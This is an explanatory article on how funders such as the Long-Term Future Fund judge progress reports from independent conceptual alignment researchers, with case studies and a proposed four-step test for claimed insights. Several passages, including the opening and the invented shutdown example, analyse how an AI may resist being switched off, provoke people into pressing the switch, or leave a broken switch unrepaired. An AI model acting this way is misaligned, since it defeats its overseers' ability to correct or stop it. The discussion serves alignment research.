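# How grantmakers read progress updates from independent conceptual alignment researchers

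## The funders, the researchers and the work being judged

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. Much of the research happens inside AI companies, universities and institutes, but a small number of people work on it alone. They think, write and do mathematics, living on grants that last six to twelve months, and they have to ask a funder for more when the money runs out. The evaluator who opens such a request may find a few blog posts, some notes and a description of a new way of seeing the problem, with no trained model to test and no table of results. The evaluator then has to decide whether the past year's thinking was worth funding and whether another year would be.

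This work is usually called conceptual alignment research, meaning work on the ideas, definitions and arguments behind alignment. One example is research on corrigibility. A system with almost any goal will do worse at that goal once switched off, so a capable system has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if no one programmed it to value its own survival. Rewarding the system for shutting down would instead give it a reason to provoke people into switching it off. A corrigible system would do neither and would let people correct it. Researchers try to specify exactly what goal or rule would produce that behaviour, then look for cases where the definition fails.

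Progress is slow and hard to judge. Max Harms manages a small fund for corrigibility research. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (2026), he awarded Rubi Hudson $14,000 for a way of constructing goals that accept updates. He thought it was perhaps the clearest advance of the past year, but he did not consider any of the year's publications a huge leap.

A definition can look right for ten months until a counterexample in the eleventh shows that it is wrong. The researcher has then learned something, possibly something important, but has less to show than a month earlier. Adam Gleave, then an evaluator at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), faced a milder version of this problem when he assessed Joe Collman, an independent researcher (someone who lives on grants and belongs to no university, company or institute). Collman was working on debate, a proposal for supervising AI in which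 two systems argue in front of a human judge. Gleave explained in *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) that Collman had found a new problem with debate and had an idea for improving it, which involved splitting the debater into separate agents and putting one of them behind a veil of ignorance. Gleave thought the idea promising but could not assess it fully, because Collman had no detailed write-up yet. He supported a third grant, of $35,000, because high-risk, high-reward problems may not produce immediate positive results. That is true, but a researcher who is getting nowhere also lacks positive results, so the evaluator needs some other way to tell the two kinds of researcher apart.

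Funders can judge this kind of work in roughly two ways. In Zhang's *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, a public question session with the fund's evaluators, somebody asked about grants for metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress. One evaluator replied that he was confused about how anyone could know whether a person was making substantive progress on it. The questioner answered that you can judge the arguments yourself or defer to other people's judgement. Grantmakers call the first the inside view. The outside view relies on evidence that doesn't require following the idea, such as the researcher's track record or a reference from another researcher. The two views can conflict. Another answer in the session described projects that no one at the fund believed in on the inside view, but whose authors had done useful work before or had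 endorsements from people who had. The evaluators disagreed about how much that should count.

Both views are based partly on the researcher's progress update, a personal account of what they produced during the grant period, and partly on their published posts, papers, proofs, code and talks, which anyone can inspect.

John Wentworth, an independent researcher whose LTFF grants began in 2019, works on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which shows how hard the inside view can be. The hypothesis is that, for much of the world, very different minds, including AI systems, tend to learn the same high-level concepts (such as "tree" or "car") because of how the world is structured. For example, a sealed jar of gas holds more molecules than anyone could track, but nearly all the detail about their positions and speeds is lost over a short distance. Someone across the room needs only a few numbers,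 such as temperature and pressure, to predict what the jar will do, and any other mind with limited memory would probably settle on the same few. If the hypothesis is true, developers might be able to find a concept they care about inside an AI system, in a form they recognise, and aim the system at it. Otherwise, the system's concepts might match ours only in the situations that somebody has checked. An evaluator can understand this in five minutes and still have no quick way of telling whether a year spent on the mathematics has brought a usable result any nearer.

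### The Long-Term Future Fund

The LTFF was part of EA Funds, a grantmaking organisation in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. The fund started in 2017 and closed in August 2026, and EA Funds says it made more than 820 grants in that time, worth just under $35 million. Asya Bergal, who became its chair in 2021, later described it as one of the first grantmakers to make small grants to individuals, when few others would.

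Nearly all of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers, who evaluated its grants, had other jobs. Bergal (2023), in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, put their usual commitment at three to ten hours a week, and EA Funds had only one full-time employee, Caleb Parikh. This was partly deliberate, because the fund wanted the judgement of people who spend most of their time on the kind of work it funds, and those people have little time to evaluate grants.

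Until 2021 the fund ran three rounds a year, with about 50 applications in each, and then it began to accept applications at any time. In 2020 it received 211 applications and made 34 grants, worth about $1.3 million. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million. The average grant hardly changed (about $38,000 in the first period and $35,000 in the second), so the fund grew by making many more decisions about small grants.

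One manager estimated in September 2023 that the fund handled this volume with around 1.5 full-time equivalents. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 3,000 hours, or three and a half hours per application, including paperwork and correspondence. Quick rejections free up some time for hard cases, but checking a year of someone's mathematics takes days, and the LTFF was not set up to provide that much time.

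It is less clear how many people read each application. Bergal wrote that by default one manager evaluated it and she gave it a second look. In a question session a few weeks later, one answer was that two or three people rated each application, with more for bigger decisions and for applications close to the funding bar, which is the lowest expected value at which a fund will make a grant. Another answer was that a single manager evaluated the vast majority of grants and the chair did a sanity check afterwards. These accounts are compatible if the two or three raters included the chair. Debate among managers had also become rare. Bergal thought the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

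The funding bar depends on how much money is available, so a theorist could do equally good work two years in a row and get different funding decisions. When donations ran short in 2023, managers held applications that met the old bar but not the new one while they waited to see whether more money would arrive.

Luck partly determined whether the one careful reader could follow the work. Bergal reported that the fund had long had trouble hiring managers, especially in technical alignment, because people who are good at the research generally want to do it themselves. Gleave and Evan Hubinger, who had explained most of the alignment grants in the July 2021 report, had both left by the time she wrote. A former manager replied that managers with so little time relied heavily on their personal networks and other people's impressions, which made applicants they already knew much more likely to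 get money.

### What the public record leaves out

Most of what an outsider can learn about these decisions comes from payout reports, in which the LTFF listed its grants and explained some of them. Two changes reduced this information. In 2021 the fund began letting grantees choose not to appear in public reports. Bergal also stopped requiring managers to write the reports, because they were already struggling to keep up with applications, and the fund moved to a database of grants. She had hoped that individual managers would keep publishing their reasoning anyway, but later wrote that it was obvious in hindsight that they wouldn't without her active encouragement.

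From January 2022 to April 2023, 11% of the money the fund recommended went to grants it did not report publicly. Managers put their total recommendations for those months at about $13 million, so the unreported part comes to roughly $1.4 million, though I would not give that figure too much weight.

The larger gap is in the written reasons for grants. The fund stopped publishing detailed reports just before those sixteen months, which account for over a third of everything it ever gave, if most of the recommended grants went ahead. The written explanations therefore come disproportionately from an earlier period, when the fund was smaller and had different people on it.

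Rejections left even less of a written record. The fund rarely gave feedback to applicants it turned down, and one manager pointed out that criticising particular applications in public might look like punching down. The fund also showed its payout reports to grantees before publishing them, which probably discouraged bluntness. A manager's published reason for funding a theorist is decent evidence of what that manager thought and was willing to say knowing the grantee would read it. Readers mostly have to infer how the same manager treated theorists who got no funding.

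### Who pays in late 2026

The LTFF no longer has managers or a budget, and it doesn't accept applications or donations. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), Parikh, its outgoing lead, wrote that he and the other managers had more valuable things to do and that many other funders had entered the field since 2017. He also mentioned friction with the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that houses EA Funds. He said some of the grants that excited him most, such as grants to individuals, were legally awkward for the charity. He retired the name because he thought the fund's track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and a new team would not have earned it.

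About $2.8 million of the remaining money was to go to existing applicants and similar projects, and about $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. A theorist whom the LTFF used to fund therefore cannot get a renewal, meaning a further grant from the same funder for similar work. The closest alternative is to find the same grantmakers at another funder.

Several of them are at Lightcone Commons, a platform that Oliver Habryka, a long-serving LTFF manager, launched in July 2026. The LTFF sent it most of its live applications, with the applicants' consent, and planned to distribute much of its remaining money there. Habryka (2026) explained in *Lightcone Commons* that each evaluator ranks projects in order of preference, and each funder decides which evaluators to follow and how closely. Funders who want the same project split the cost in proportion to how much they are giving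 away. Nobody has a veto, so a theorist needs to convince only one evaluator whom some funder trusts. The evaluators Habryka had confirmed by July included himself, Parikh, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who have both worked on conceptual alignment for many years. That makes the platform look more favorable to theory than most.

Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, and Lightcone Commons has since decided its grants. Individuals can apply at any time, but someone who just missed the August deadline would wait five months for an answer, nearly as long as a six-month grant lasts. Funders can shorten the wait by giving chosen people a budget to make grants immediately.

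The Transformative AI Fund has a full-time head, which the LTFF lacked. Lowe Lundin previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation and worked on AI in venture capital. The fund started with about $1 million. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, it typically grants $10,000 to $150,000 and invites individuals to apply. Its scope includes technical research, without specifically including or excluding theory. EA Funds embraces hits-based giving, which means funding many projects that will probably fail because a few successes may make up for the rest. This approach suits speculative theory. But EA Funds also argues that the field lacks new organisations, and it wants to help start new work. A theorist asking for a fourth year of funding on the same question fits neither priority. The fund has promised quarterly reports explaining a selection of its grants, starting before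 the end of 2026, so outsiders may soon be able to see how it treats such applicants.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mainly for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, using the same ranking method that Lightcone Commons adopted. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists sums totaling about $34 million. Applications for the 2026 round closed in April, and the fund estimated that it would give out $20 million to $40 million, according to the listing site Granted AI. The fund changes its assessors regularly, which makes it harder for applicants to learn what pleases them. It also means that a returning theorist may have to explain their work from the beginning to new assessors.

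Manifund gives individual regrantors a budget and lets them choose the grants. It had 16 regrantors in mid-2023, and Gleave became one after leaving the LTFF. An LTFF manager conceded at the time that Manifund was probably faster. As of late 2026, Lightcone Commons also draws on Manifund's applications, and Manifund runs *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants that it compiles from public sources. *Trace* may eventually provide some of the information that the payout reports no longer cover.

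Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until recently, is far larger. It has handled more than a billion dollars in grants for Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It has not always been easy to approach. In September 2023 an employee said that it had no open application for direct AI safety research and only one person working full-time on technical AI safety grants. That was three years ago, and the staff shortage may well have eased. Moskovitz was also expected to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, which gives theorists another route to his money.

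The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, runs the Alignment Project, the most openly theoretical of the large programmes. In February 2026 it announced 60 grants, and UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists mathematics, learning theory and economics among their fields. The programme has £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and projects typically get between £50,000 and £1 million. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues for supporting conceptual work outside the large laboratories because today's dominant methods might not scale as expected, in which case research that does not depend on them would matter most.

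A lone theorist may still find the Alignment Project hard to enter. The institute first screened applications for feasibility, "actionability" and the capability of the team, and a person with a half-formed idea and no team will struggle on all three. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and shortlisted 101. It helped the shortlisted applicants sharpen their plans and budgets, then sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. The projects it highlighted came from a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, from economists at Yale and MIT, and from Stanford. The institute planned to open its next round in the summer of 2026.

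Harms's Corrigibility Research Fund avoids part of the forecasting problem by paying for work that already exists. It gave out $75,000 in prizes over the summer and autumn of 2026 and hoped to add more than $60,000 in December, but prizes on that scale don't support a theorist for a year.

All of this funding depends on fortunes closely tied to AI. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz are both heavily exposed to AI companies, and asked how likely the leading laboratories were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted reported an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Such a fall would lead several of these funders to raise their bar for grants at once, regardless of what the theorists had produced that year.

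## What researchers put in their progress updates

An evaluator at any funder will probably start with the researcher's own account of the past year. It is quick to read and comes from the person who knows the work best, but that person also has the most to gain from a favourable reading. Researchers write these accounts for different audiences, which affects what they include.

### Who asks for an update

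Often the update is part of the next application. Manifund (2024) has such a form on a test page of its development site, though real applicants may have seen different wording. Applicants describe their track record, including failures, and anyone whose project relates to an earlier EA Funds grant explains how that grant went. Researchers who are running out of savings therefore have a reason to emphasize the months that went well, since they are reporting on the last grant in the same document they use to apply for the next.

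The LTFF also required progress reports from its grantees, as part of the Centre for Effective Altruism's due diligence. Grantees had to document how they had spent the money, which doesn't necessarily show an evaluator whether the research made progress. A theorist who spent a grant on rent and food while thinking about corrigibility has used it as agreed, even if the work produced no results.

The fund's managers promised a detailed evaluation of past work only when a grantee applied for renewal. Otherwise they looked back informally, mainly at grants that had been controversial or had gone especially well or badly. One manager liked this arrangement because the evaluation would affect a funding decision, and he expected many grantees to reapply. But someone who took one grant and then left the field could easily go without a detailed evaluation, so the fund probably learned least about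 these people.

In the Long-Term Future Fund's public question session of December 2020, Gleave said that for a grant to be renewed, the applicant had to be making "strong progress" and the fund had to believe that working independently was still their best option. Managers sometimes noted informally what would convince them that a grant had been a good idea, but they had no formal process for writing it down in advance. An evaluator reading an update a year later therefore had no agreed target to compare it with, and the best substitute was usually the researcher's plan from the previous application.

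Outsiders saw little of what researchers put in their updates. Bergal and Vollmer (2021), in *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees*, assured individuals that opting out of public reports would very rarely affect their chances of getting a grant. Someone who opted out could send the fund a full account of the year without anyone else learning that the grant existed.

Researchers who raise money on Manifund have a more public audience. Anyone can read a proposal there and pledge money to it, so people who read a later update can look up what the researcher promised. That makes it harder to change the goal quietly. It may also make a theorist less willing to mention a half-formed doubt that they might have shared in an email to one fund manager.

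Some theorists also voluntarily publish a review of their year. These reviews are the easiest updates to study because several years of them may be available to compare.

### A plan and a report, a year apart

Steven Byrnes studies how to make AI safe if it learns by the same principles as the human brain. The Astera Institute has paid him since August 2022, so he wasn't asking for a renewal when he wrote his recent reviews, which probably made it easier to admit to a difficult year. He skipped the review for 2023.

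In *My AGI safety research—2024 review, ’25 plans* (2024), Byrnes described a problem that had stumped him since 2019. He wanted to know how inborn social drives, such as compassion, spite and the wish to be liked, work in the brain, because developers might one day want to build something similar into an AI. This is hard to explain because the learning part of the brain starts out blank and stores what it learns as unlabeled patterns. If Jun tells you that Xiu thinks you're cute, your brain stores the news as one of these patterns, yet it sets off an inborn reaction. Something has to connect the pattern to the reaction, and your genes contain no information about Xiu.

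Byrnes also said that an answer should be readable pseudocode (a program written out informally) that fits everyday behaviour, makes evolutionary sense and comes with an account of how neurons carry it out. He called 2024 a banner year because he had finally published a sketch of how some of these drives might work. His three requirements are very helpful to an evaluator because anyone can compare the sketch with them. Judging whether the sketch is correct takes a neuroscientist, and Byrnes conceded that many details were still hazy.

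Until late 2023 he had a vague idea of the mechanism but could not name a specific instinct that it explained. In an honest update on this problem in 2022, he could have reported little more than that vague idea, and anyone funding him a year at a time might reasonably have concluded that he was stuck.

At the end of 2024 he wrote down what he expected to do next. A year later he published *My AGI safety research—2025 review, ’26 plans* (2025), so readers can compare what he expected to do with what he reported doing.

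| Planned at the end of 2024 | Reported at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Return to the big picture and ask what reward function a brain-like AI should have | Spent most of the year on this and published a series of posts, but has no solution |
| Consider training environments and ways of testing the AI | Lists both again in the plan for 2026 |
| Go back to the neuroscience of social instincts later on | Wrote three follow-up posts, left his wider neuroscience work on hold and published his to-do list for others to use |
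| Probably turn some posts into a peer-reviewed paper for a neuroscience journal in the spring | Doesn't mention the paper, but turned his 15-post introduction to the subject into a 200-page preprint |
| Continue teaching and outreach | Gave two podcast interviews, revised his standard talk and attended two conferences and a workshop |

A reader who hadn't seen last year's plan wouldn't notice that the journal paper had disappeared. Its disappearance may be harmless, since Byrnes had only called the paper probable and later decided that other work mattered more. An evaluator who noticed could settle the question with a one-line email.

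Byrnes also did things he hadn't planned. He spent a week in January on the heritability of human traits, out of curiosity, and says it has been very useful since. He also argued at length with two people about the economics of superintelligence and doesn't seem to have persuaded either of them. The week on heritability may have been worth more than some of his planned work, though only Byrnes is in a position to judge that, and an evaluator could see both activities as distractions.

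Byrnes compared his research in 2024 to zipping down a street and his research in 2025 to wading through waist-deep mud. He said he had slowed down because he had moved from neuroscience to a harder problem, making brain-like AI safe. In neuroscience, other people have already done many of the relevant experiments, and an answer definitely exists because the brain works somehow. Nobody has built a brain-like AI to experiment on, and there may be no way to make one safe. Byrnes thinks the harder problem is more valuable to work on, but a funder who compared only his progress in the two years would conclude that he should go back to neuroscience.

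### What a reader can check

The 2025 review contains most of the kinds of statement that theorists make in updates, and some are much easier to check than others.

In his update, Byrnes says he felt proudest of his progress on reward functions, the rules that score an AI's behaviour while it learns. He wanted to understand how such a rule could produce an AI that isn't a ruthless optimiser. His results include a glossary of terms that he invented or began using in 2025 and now finds indispensable. Anyone can read the glossary, but readers have only his word that it is useful to him. The evidence would be stronger if another researcher had used the terms to solve a problem. During the year he also kept a list of things he hadn't known in 2024, which he says got pretty long. An evaluator would do well to ask for it.

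Counting posts is a poor way to measure results, even for a writer as productive as Byrnes, because each post counts the same whether or not he still fully agrees with it. In 2025 he wrote two posts about whether an AI would keep the desires its developers gave it as it kept learning. He called them meaningful progress but added that he wasn't sure he still stood by everything in the second.

Theorists also report reformulations of problems, which are easy to oversell. For several years Byrnes had two rough plans for making a brain-like AI safe. Developers could shape its desires directly, for example by making it want to follow the law, or they could give it a reward function modelled on human social instincts and let decent desires develop from that. During 2025 he realised that these were two points on a spectrum. A researcher writing for a funder might have presented this as the year's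 central insight, but Byrnes wrote that it hadn't really helped him, and "I kinda think the whole spectrum stinks." Readers can follow the reformulation in his post, but they know it hadn't led anywhere yet only because he said so.

Changes of belief are easiest to follow when the researcher has recorded the old belief. Byrnes's biggest concern about the second plan is now that human instincts may produce good behaviour only in something that runs at human speed, lives among humans and can't overpower them. A reader can assess that argument, but can't easily tell how confident he was in the plan before the concern occurred to him. Wentworth made it easier to compare his old and new beliefs in *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022) by repeating his forecast from the year before, which gave his research plan a better than even chance of working in time.

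Corrections can be hard to interpret. In early 2024 Byrnes replaced a flawed post about what it means to like or admire someone, and in 2025 he published an important correction to the replacement. He may be unusually good at noticing his own mistakes, or the underlying idea may be shaky. Either would produce the same record of corrections, so an evaluator has to read the versions to tell which it is.

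Abandoned work is similarly hard to judge. Byrnes had meant to write about a world with many competing AIs, but ended up with a pile of notes and "much lingering confusion". By then he expected a single AI to dominate, which made the question seem moot, so he dropped it for the time being. He gives his argument for a single dominant AI in an earlier post. But a researcher may drop a question because it no longer matters or because they are stuck, and Byrnes admits to some of both. In his 2024 review, he wrote that he had followed many leads that were mostly dead ends, but he didn't list them, so other researchers can't avoid them and an evaluator can't judge whether they were worth trying.

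Evaluators rely almost entirely on the researcher's word for how they spent their time. Byrnes estimated that in the second half of 2022 he spent about 45% of his working time on his main project, 45% on other research and 10% on outreach. In 2025 he mentioned spending a day or two on one blog reply and a week on heritability. These figures can reassure an evaluator that a side project stayed small, but they don't measure progress on the main project.

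Information about who used or criticised the work is more valuable, because the evaluator can contact those people. Byrnes reported that several people, whom he didn't name, wanted to cite his introductory series but were unable or unwilling to put forum posts in a bibliography, which is partly why he made the preprint. He named Seth Herd, a co-worker who caught a critical mistake in a draft about social drives, prompting a complete rewrite, and Sharmake Farah, whose sceptical questions led directly to another post. An evaluator can read Farah's questions in public comment threads but would have to ask Herd about the draft.

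The premise behind Byrnes's programme is easy to skim past because it hardly changes from year to year. He guesses that today's language models will stop improving before they become a new intelligent species that could run the world by itself, and that brain-like AI will eventually get there. He marked this part of the 2025 review as mostly copied from the previous one. In both versions he concedes that the models haven't plateaued yet, then adds, "But any day now, right?" He also argues that nobody knows which kind of AI will come first and very few people are preparing for the brain-like kind, which doesn't depend on his guess. Still, a funder could fairly ask what further progress in language models over the next year would change his mind. *My research agenda and work* makes the opposite bet, that language models with added systems for continuous learning and planning are the likeliest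 route to an AI capable of taking control, though it concedes that something like Byrnes's brain-like AI could overtake them. These are two serious researchers who disagree about which problem needs solving, and an evaluator couldn't settle that disagreement from either one's report of a productive year.

Plans for the coming year are useful mainly to the next evaluator. For 2026 Byrnes intended to solve the alignment problem for brain-like AI, prove that no solution exists, or make progress towards either. He was almost certain to do at least one of these. His immediate next steps were more specific. He wanted to work out what would happen if somebody built an AI with something like human social instincts, and whether a learning AI would keep the desires it started with. His next review should be due around the end of 2026, and a reader can check whether it answers either question.

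### How the LTFF reported outcomes

The LTFF occasionally published a short account of what a grant had led to. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) covers eleven months in which the fund paid out 141 grants. Zhang wrote up seven of these at some length across the report's two published versions, and ended three of the write-ups with a note headed "Outcomes".

Only one of the three notes cites a progress report. That note appears in the version that Zhang and colleagues posted on the forum LessWrong, and is about Gabriel Mukobi, who received $40,680 towards a master's degree at Stanford. Mukobi had told the fund that the grant let him study and do research instead of taking part-time jobs. He had produced several publications, which received favourable media coverage, and four of the six PhD programmes he applied to had accepted him. He had also finished early and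 wouldn't need all the money. An evaluator could confirm nearly all of this within an hour, except what Mukobi would have done without the grant, which matters most for deciding whether the money made a difference.

The other two notes are based on publicly available papers. Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid received $40,000 to turn their finished blog posts on steering AI models into academic publications. Zhang reported that two preprints were available but that, as far as he knew, no conference or journal had formally published either. The grant's stated purpose was a conference publication, so a reader can see how far the project had got.

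Joshua Clymer received $1,500 for computing time to study whether models that learn to follow instructions on easy tasks will also follow them on hard ones. His paper found that they don't naturally do so. This was a good result for the grant, though disappointing for anyone hoping to align AI this way, and Zhang could explain it in a couple of sentences. A theorist reporting that a definition had failed would usually need several pages just to explain what the definition was for.

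Zhang's account of Logan Smith has no such heading, though it does describe results. The listed purpose of Smith's six-month, $40,000 grant was to build language-model tools to help alignment researchers, but Zhang praised Smith's work on sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Smith had evidently changed direction during two years of LTFF support, and Zhang doesn't explain when or why. The change seems to have gone well, but an evaluator who held Smith to the listed purpose would have marked the grant as a failure.

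None of the seven grants was for conceptual alignment research, and Zhang warned that his selection was probably unrepresentative. The notes therefore can't show whether or how the fund would have condensed a conceptual researcher's progress report. EA Funds has promised that the Transformative AI Fund's quarterly reports will include some impact assessment, which may eventually provide an example.

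### Grantees' words beside the funder's

In *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* (2025), Scott Alexander, who makes grants through his blog Astral Codex Ten, quoted his grantees' own updates and added his comments. The LTFF never published anything like this on the same scale. Most of the projects have nothing to do with AI, and many are in medicine or public policy. But Alexander was often reading about work outside his expertise, a difficulty he shared with people who evaluate theorists.

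He had announced his first group of grants in late 2021, so these grantees were reporting after about three years. Of the first 24 projects on the list, six sent no update:

- a search for the molecular targets of antibiotics
- mobile slaughterhouses to prevent African swine fever
- a gel to heal the brain after strokes
- a researcher's independent work before a PhD
- a wiki on forecasting
- disaster modelling by the organisation ALLFED

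Silence doesn't show that all six projects failed. Many grantees told Alexander that his request had gone to their spam folder, and he published before many others had replied. He also found evidence of activity on his own. The researcher's LinkedIn page suggested that he had started his PhD, and the stroke team's website listed many recent publications. Alexander couldn't tell what those publications meant for patients, so he asked an AI model to summarise them. The summary suggested that the team was several years from human use, which he considered about average for such a device. The wiki still existed but wasn't very active, and it is the only one of the six projects for which silence seems informative.

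More detail didn't always help Alexander judge an update. A start-up trying to make human eggs and sperm in the laboratory reported that it had increased the activity of certain genes up to 800-fold. Alexander commented that the only evaluator he trusted to understand this had recently started a competing company, so he would have to hope that it was good. Despite its precise numbers, the update was no easier for him to check than a page of unfamiliar mathematics.

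One grantmaker could verify that a team had finished its project, a survey of public attitudes to trials that deliberately infect volunteers, because the team had published a paper. He liked the paper but couldn't tell whether it would change anyone's mind or make such trials more likely. He called this a microcosm of what frustrates him about grantmaking. Someone evaluating a theorist's work can likewise establish that a proof is correct and still not know what effect it will have.

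Some of the updates told Alexander things he should have known. He had funded a project to replicate new psychology experiments, and he admitted he felt bad about missing that it had been running for years. It had completed eleven replications, nine of them successful. A funder who can overlook a grantee with a website and press coverage can easily overlook a theorist who posts on a forum twice a year.

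Alexander tolerated changes of plan. One team had set out to write software for checking the designs of clinical trials, and made its method about ten million times more efficient. Then GPT-4 came out and the team switched to AI safety. Alexander wrote that he almost always approves of that switch, but he still wondered what might have become of the original project. The team's leader replied that by 2030 AI seemed likely to take over the kind of software they had planned, though not yet the mathematics behind it. Alexander got this explanation, which is more than most updates include about abandoned work, because he had asked about the original project.

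The bluntest update came from a researcher who was studying how the brain represents the precision of its own information. He found that the problem was harder than he had expected and would take more work than Alexander could realistically fund. He moved on to something else and returned the money, and Alexander thanked him for his honesty. A theorist who reaches the same conclusion ten months into a year's stipend has already spent most of it on living expenses. They can still report the problem honestly, but doing so may keep them from getting another grant.

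## Testing an insight that is stated but not demonstrated

The hardest claim to evaluate in a theorist's update is some version of "I now understand the problem better." That understanding may be the most valuable result of the year, but researchers also make the claim when they have nothing else to report, and they may sincerely believe it in both cases.

### What the sentence can mean

Sometimes the researcher has cleared up a confusion. For example, some people in AI safety use "goal-directed" to mean that a system plans ahead, while others mean only that an observer can predict it by pretending it has a goal. A researcher who notices that a well-known argument switches from one meaning to the other has learned something, even if the only result is that the argument has to be discarded.

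The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) knowingly paid for work like this. In its payout report *May 2021* (2021), Gleave explained a $60,000 grant to Adam Shimi, who had a doctorate in the theory of distributed computing and planned to formalise goal-directedness. Gleave doubted that Shimi or anyone else would find a definition everyone accepted. But he thought that trying could expose hidden assumptions, and he expected it to lead eventually to a more precise classification of the different kinds of goal-directedness.

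The researcher may instead have ruled out an approach. For example, someone could spend four months on a proposal to reward an AI for shutting down before noticing that the AI would then provoke people into pressing the off switch. That is a real result, even though the researcher has no written work to show for it. It is most useful if other people were about to try the same approach, but they benefit only if the researcher writes down why it failed.

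The insight may also be a better question. This is the easiest kind of insight to think you've had when you haven't, because a new question nearly always feels like progress. Byrnes discovered that his two plans lay on a single spectrum, which was a new way of seeing the problem, but by his own account it hadn't helped. A better question should change what the researcher does next, for example by making them drop a line of work or look at a different case first.

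People can also feel that they understand something when they don't. Alexander received 654 applications for his 2025 grants and funded 42. In *ACX Grants Results 2025* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), he told the rest that many had great ideas but a few were suffering from "LLM psychosis", meaning delusions that develop in long conversations with a chatbot. Those applicants presumably believed they had found something. They are an extreme case, but an evaluator can't treat a researcher's conviction as evidence in milder cases either.

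### Judging the idea or trusting someone else

In September 2023, Wei Dai asked the LTFF whether it had rejected any promising proposals on metaphilosophy. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?* describes Dai as a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography and his long-standing contributions to AI safety and decision theory. Linchuan Zhang, speaking for himself, replied that he couldn't recall seeing such a proposal. The closest he could think of were a few esoteric applications of decision theory. He found the subject interesting and asked Dai how to recognise progress in it.

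Dai guessed that the method was the same as for any other philosophical topic: judge the arguments yourself, defer to other people, or do both. He added that the lack of a less subjective method was a major reason for his interest in metaphilosophy. If someone worked out how philosophical problems get solved, funders would hopefully have a better way to judge philosophical ideas, unless philosophical questions turned out to have no right answers.

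It is hard to find a third option for conceptual work, because when a researcher claims to see a problem more clearly, there is nothing to run or check. By contrast, a funder who doubts an experiment can pay someone to run it again. A computer can check that a proof is valid, although a person still has to decide whether its definitions capture what anybody meant by "corrigible".

Most of the apparent alternatives are forms of deference. A track record consists largely of earlier readers' judgements, and a published paper reflects the judgement of its reviewers. Asking an AI model is also deference, and the evaluator probably hasn't tested how well the model judges alignment theory. Waiting to see whether other researchers adopt the idea would help, but the theorist needs money before then.

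Neither judging the insight themselves nor deferring to others is very reliable for grantmakers. Parikh wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that grantmakers rarely have deep models of an area without many years of experience in it, which makes it hard for them to build conviction in promising ideas that others overlook or look down on. Deferring doesn't solve this, because the people they would ask may be the ones overlooking the idea. An evaluator can instead get the researcher to write down something specific enough to judge.

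### A test in four steps

An evaluator can ask four questions about any claimed insight. This is a suggested procedure, not one taken from the LTFF.

1. What did the researcher believe before, and what do they believe now?
2. What does the new view rule out?
3. Can a reader put it in different words and apply it to a case that the researcher didn't mention?
4. What would show that it is wrong?

If possible, the old belief should come from last year's application or an old post, because people easily convince themselves that they half-knew something all along. If the new view rules out nothing that the researcher took seriously a year ago, it is either very early or empty. In the third step, the new case matters more than the rewording, because a reader can paraphrase a sentence without understanding it. The answer to the fourth question will usually be a counterexample or a faulty assumption,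 because there is rarely anything to measure.

Here are two invented versions of a paragraph from the same imaginary researcher, who works on getting an AI to accept shutdown. This is the weak one:

> I spent most of this period on shutdown, and I now understand the problem much better. I had been thinking about it the wrong way. The incentives around the off switch are subtler than people assume, and seeing this has cleared up several of my earlier confusions. It also suggests some promising directions, which I plan to explore next.

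And this is the strong one, also invented:

> I spent most of this period on shutdown. In January I thought the solution was to reward the AI just enough for shutting down that it wouldn't care whether anyone pressed the switch. I now think that can't work on its own. An AI that doesn't care whether anyone presses the switch also doesn't care whether the switch works, so it won't use any resources to fix a broken one. That rules out both schemes in my last application. I'd change my mind if someone showed me an AI that is rewarded only for shutting down, doesn't try to influence whether anyone presses the switch, and still repairs it.

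The weak paragraph fails at every step. The researcher doesn't say what the wrong way of thinking was or rule out any approach. A reader could repeat the point about subtle incentives but couldn't use it to predict anything, so no evidence could count against it. A quick way to spot this kind of writing is to swap in terms from another topic. If you replace "shutdown" with "debate" and "the switch" with "the judge", the paragraph reads just as well.

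The strong paragraph gives the evaluator an earlier belief to look up and two schemes that the insight should rule out. The argument is also easy to check with small numbers. Suppose that carrying on is worth 100 to the AI and shutting down is worth nothing, so it resists shutdown. With a reward of 100 for shutting down, it is indifferent to whether the switch is pressed. With a reward of 101, it has a reason to get someone to press it. Now suppose the reward is 100, but the switch is broken and repairing it reduces the AI's total by 1. The AI gets 99 if it repairs the switch and 100 if it doesn't, whether or not anyone then presses it, so it leaves the switch broken.

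For the third step, a reader might imagine an AI that must email its plans to a human reviewer, who can veto them. Its designers have given it just enough extra reward to make it indifferent to vetoes. If the insight is right, the AI won't look for the correct address when an email bounces. The researcher never mentioned reviewers or email, so a reader who can derive this prediction has understood the idea.

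An evaluator who looks for a counterexample will soon think of rewarding the AI separately for keeping the switch working. This possibility shows that the result is narrower than it first appears, though it doesn't refute the researcher, who wrote only about rewards for shutting down. An evaluator would want to ask about it.

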